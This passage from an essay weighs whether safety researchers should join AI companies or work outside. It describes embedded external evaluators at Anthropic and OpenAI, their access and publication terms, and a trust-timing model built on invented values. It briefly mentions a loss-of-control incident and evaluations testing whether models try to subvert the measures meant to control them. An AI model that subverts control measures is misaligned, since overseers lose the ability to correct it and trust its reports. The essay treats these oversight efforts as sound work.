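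The researchers only had to convince Shah, who already had the standing to act on their work, so they didn't need to be trusted with decisions at Google themselves. But Wiblin had asked for the most useful example, so this one is weak evidence of how an ordinary outside paper fares.

Someone at a government institute would need to convince officials instead, and some officials can act without a company's consent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A government researcher with good evidence might contribute to a case like that even if no company executive trusted her. She would still have to earn her own superiors' trust, which could take as long as it would at a company. In Washington she would also work under a president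 who opposes binding rules.

### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators saw mostly what a company chose to show them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. Other evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a company is still using a model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo wanted to do embedded evaluations itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

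On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed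 in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. The six METR evaluators can't discuss what they see with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

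OpenAI followed on 16 November with a more limited pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company investigating whether its models try to subvert the measures meant to control them.

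Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

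Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that he is glad the pilot exists but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. According to Apollo's account of the terms, which he quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

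Even these terms give an evaluator the right to disagree in public, which Ruth would lack as an employee. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If Ruth had reached that conclusion in her third month at Anthropic, she would have had to raise it internally, for example in a memo to her manager.

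METR's findings on the speed of Anthropic's research came out the same day and drew a public reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of the conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis from Anthropic. He defended the heavy redactions, saying the details would show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic announced its training delay 25 days later. METR's work may have contributed to that decision, but if McCandlish already agreed with much of it, he may have needed little persuading.

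Evaluators also have political capital to protect. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies and that this affected some of its judgements. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment from companies for this work but accepts free access to their models. It would still lose something if a company stopped cooperating.

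An evaluator can begin much sooner than an adviser because the company has agreed by contract to give access. But there are very few of these jobs. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have 12 people between them, so a place on one could be as hard to get as a place among a chief executive's advisers. The number may grow, since METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If it spent the money over three years and each employee cost $500,000 a year, that would pay for about 47 people.

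### Three people choosing between a company and outside work

Suppose someone can start either an outside job or a safety job at an AI company in June 2027, *W* months before the decision window closes. The outside job does one unit of good a month. The safety job does *a* units a month, plus another *b* once leaders trust her and she can advise them. She needs *T* months to earn that trust, and *q* is the chance that she earns it and stays to use it. Joining the company is better if *aW* + *qb*(*W* − *T*) is greater than *W*. When *a* is less than one, *T* must be less than *W*[1 − (1 − *a*)/(*qb*)]. When *a* is more than one, joining is better even if leaders never trust her.

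The table applies this to three people who take 48, 18 and 6 months to earn trust, as in the earlier example. All the values are invented.

| Person | *a* | *b* | *q* | Time to trust | Longest worthwhile wait, window closes mid-2028 | Longest worthwhile wait, window closes mid-2030 | Loss if trust never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | 0.9 | 1 | 20% | 48 months | 6 months | 18 months | 10% |
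| Mid-career researcher | 0.8 | 1 | 50% | 18 months | 7 months | 22 months | 20% |
| Senior figure | 0.5 | 2 | 75% | 6 months | 8 months | 24 months | 50% |

The junior engineer shouldn't join to earn trust on either date, because she would need 48 months to earn it and would have to do so within 18 at most to break even. If the window stayed open until June 2035, she would just break even. Her decision therefore depends almost entirely on *a*, the value of her ordinary work. If she would be 10 per cent more useful inside than outside, she should join and treat any later influence as a bonus.

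A new safety hire at an AI company could build safeguards for senior colleagues to put forward, and she would learn to work in a very large codebase. 80,000 Hours considers these companies among the best places to gain career capital, which matters most early in a career. Rogero doubts that they are good places to learn, partly because he thinks they offer few chances for direct mentorship. She could test his claim by asking who would supervise her and how long that person has worked there.

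All this assumes the job is in safety. 80,000 Hours believes the vast majority of jobs at AI companies mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress towards transformative AI. For someone who thinks faster progress is dangerous, *a* could be negative in one of those jobs, and a small chance of trust in 2031 wouldn't make up for it.

The mid-career researcher has the hardest choice. If she needs 18 months to earn trust, she should join if the window closes in mid-2030 but not if it closes in mid-2028. Even with the later date, joining is only slightly better, at about 38 units compared with 36 for working outside. If her chance of earning trust is 20 per cent instead of 50, working outside is better however short the wait. If the chance is 20 per cent but a trusted adviser does three times as much good as the table assumes, joining is better even if trust takes 24 months. So she has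 to judge how much advisers change a company's decisions, which Rogero and Nanda disagree about.

Her research record also gives her the best chance of a job as an embedded evaluator. Suppose that job is worth 1.2 units a month because it combines much of an insider's information with the freedom to publish. The longest wait that would still make joining the company the better choice then falls from 22 months to seven, even if the window closes in mid-2030, and she should take the evaluator's job.

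If she never earns trust, the company job is worth taking only if she does better research there than she would outside. She might, for example, if she studies how training shapes a model's behaviour and needs to see the training, but she probably won't if she tests finished models or writes about policy. Nanda calls a paper a "portable credential", because people care about good work wherever the researcher did it. So she can keep building her reputation outside, which would shorten her wait for trust if she joined a company later.

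The senior figure has the most to gain from joining and the most to lose. She would earn trust in six months. Even if the window closed in mid-2028, joining would be worthwhile as long as she earned trust within eight months. If it closed at the end of 2027, she would need to earn trust within four, so she should stay outside. If she joined and didn't earn trust, she would do half as much good as before, because she would have given up her independence and much of her freedom to speak. She should take the job only if she expects the leaders to listen, and leave if they don't.

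Before she decides whether to join, she can learn a good deal about how much a company's leaders would listen to her. Karnofsky advised Anthropic for months before he joined full-time, and a company that wants her advice can ask for it while she works elsewhere. If its leaders ignore her then, hiring her may not make them listen. Joining adds less influence than assumed in the table if they already follow her advice, because she would have much of it anyway. A board seat, like Christiano's at OpenAI, might give her more power over a release than a job as an adviser would.

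Moving back outside could also be difficult. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and evaluators may worry about a former employee's history, especially if she still has a financial stake in the company. A senior person who joins in June 2027 and leaves disappointed a year later may be unable to take the jobs where she would then be most useful until she has sold her shares or waited out a cool-off period.
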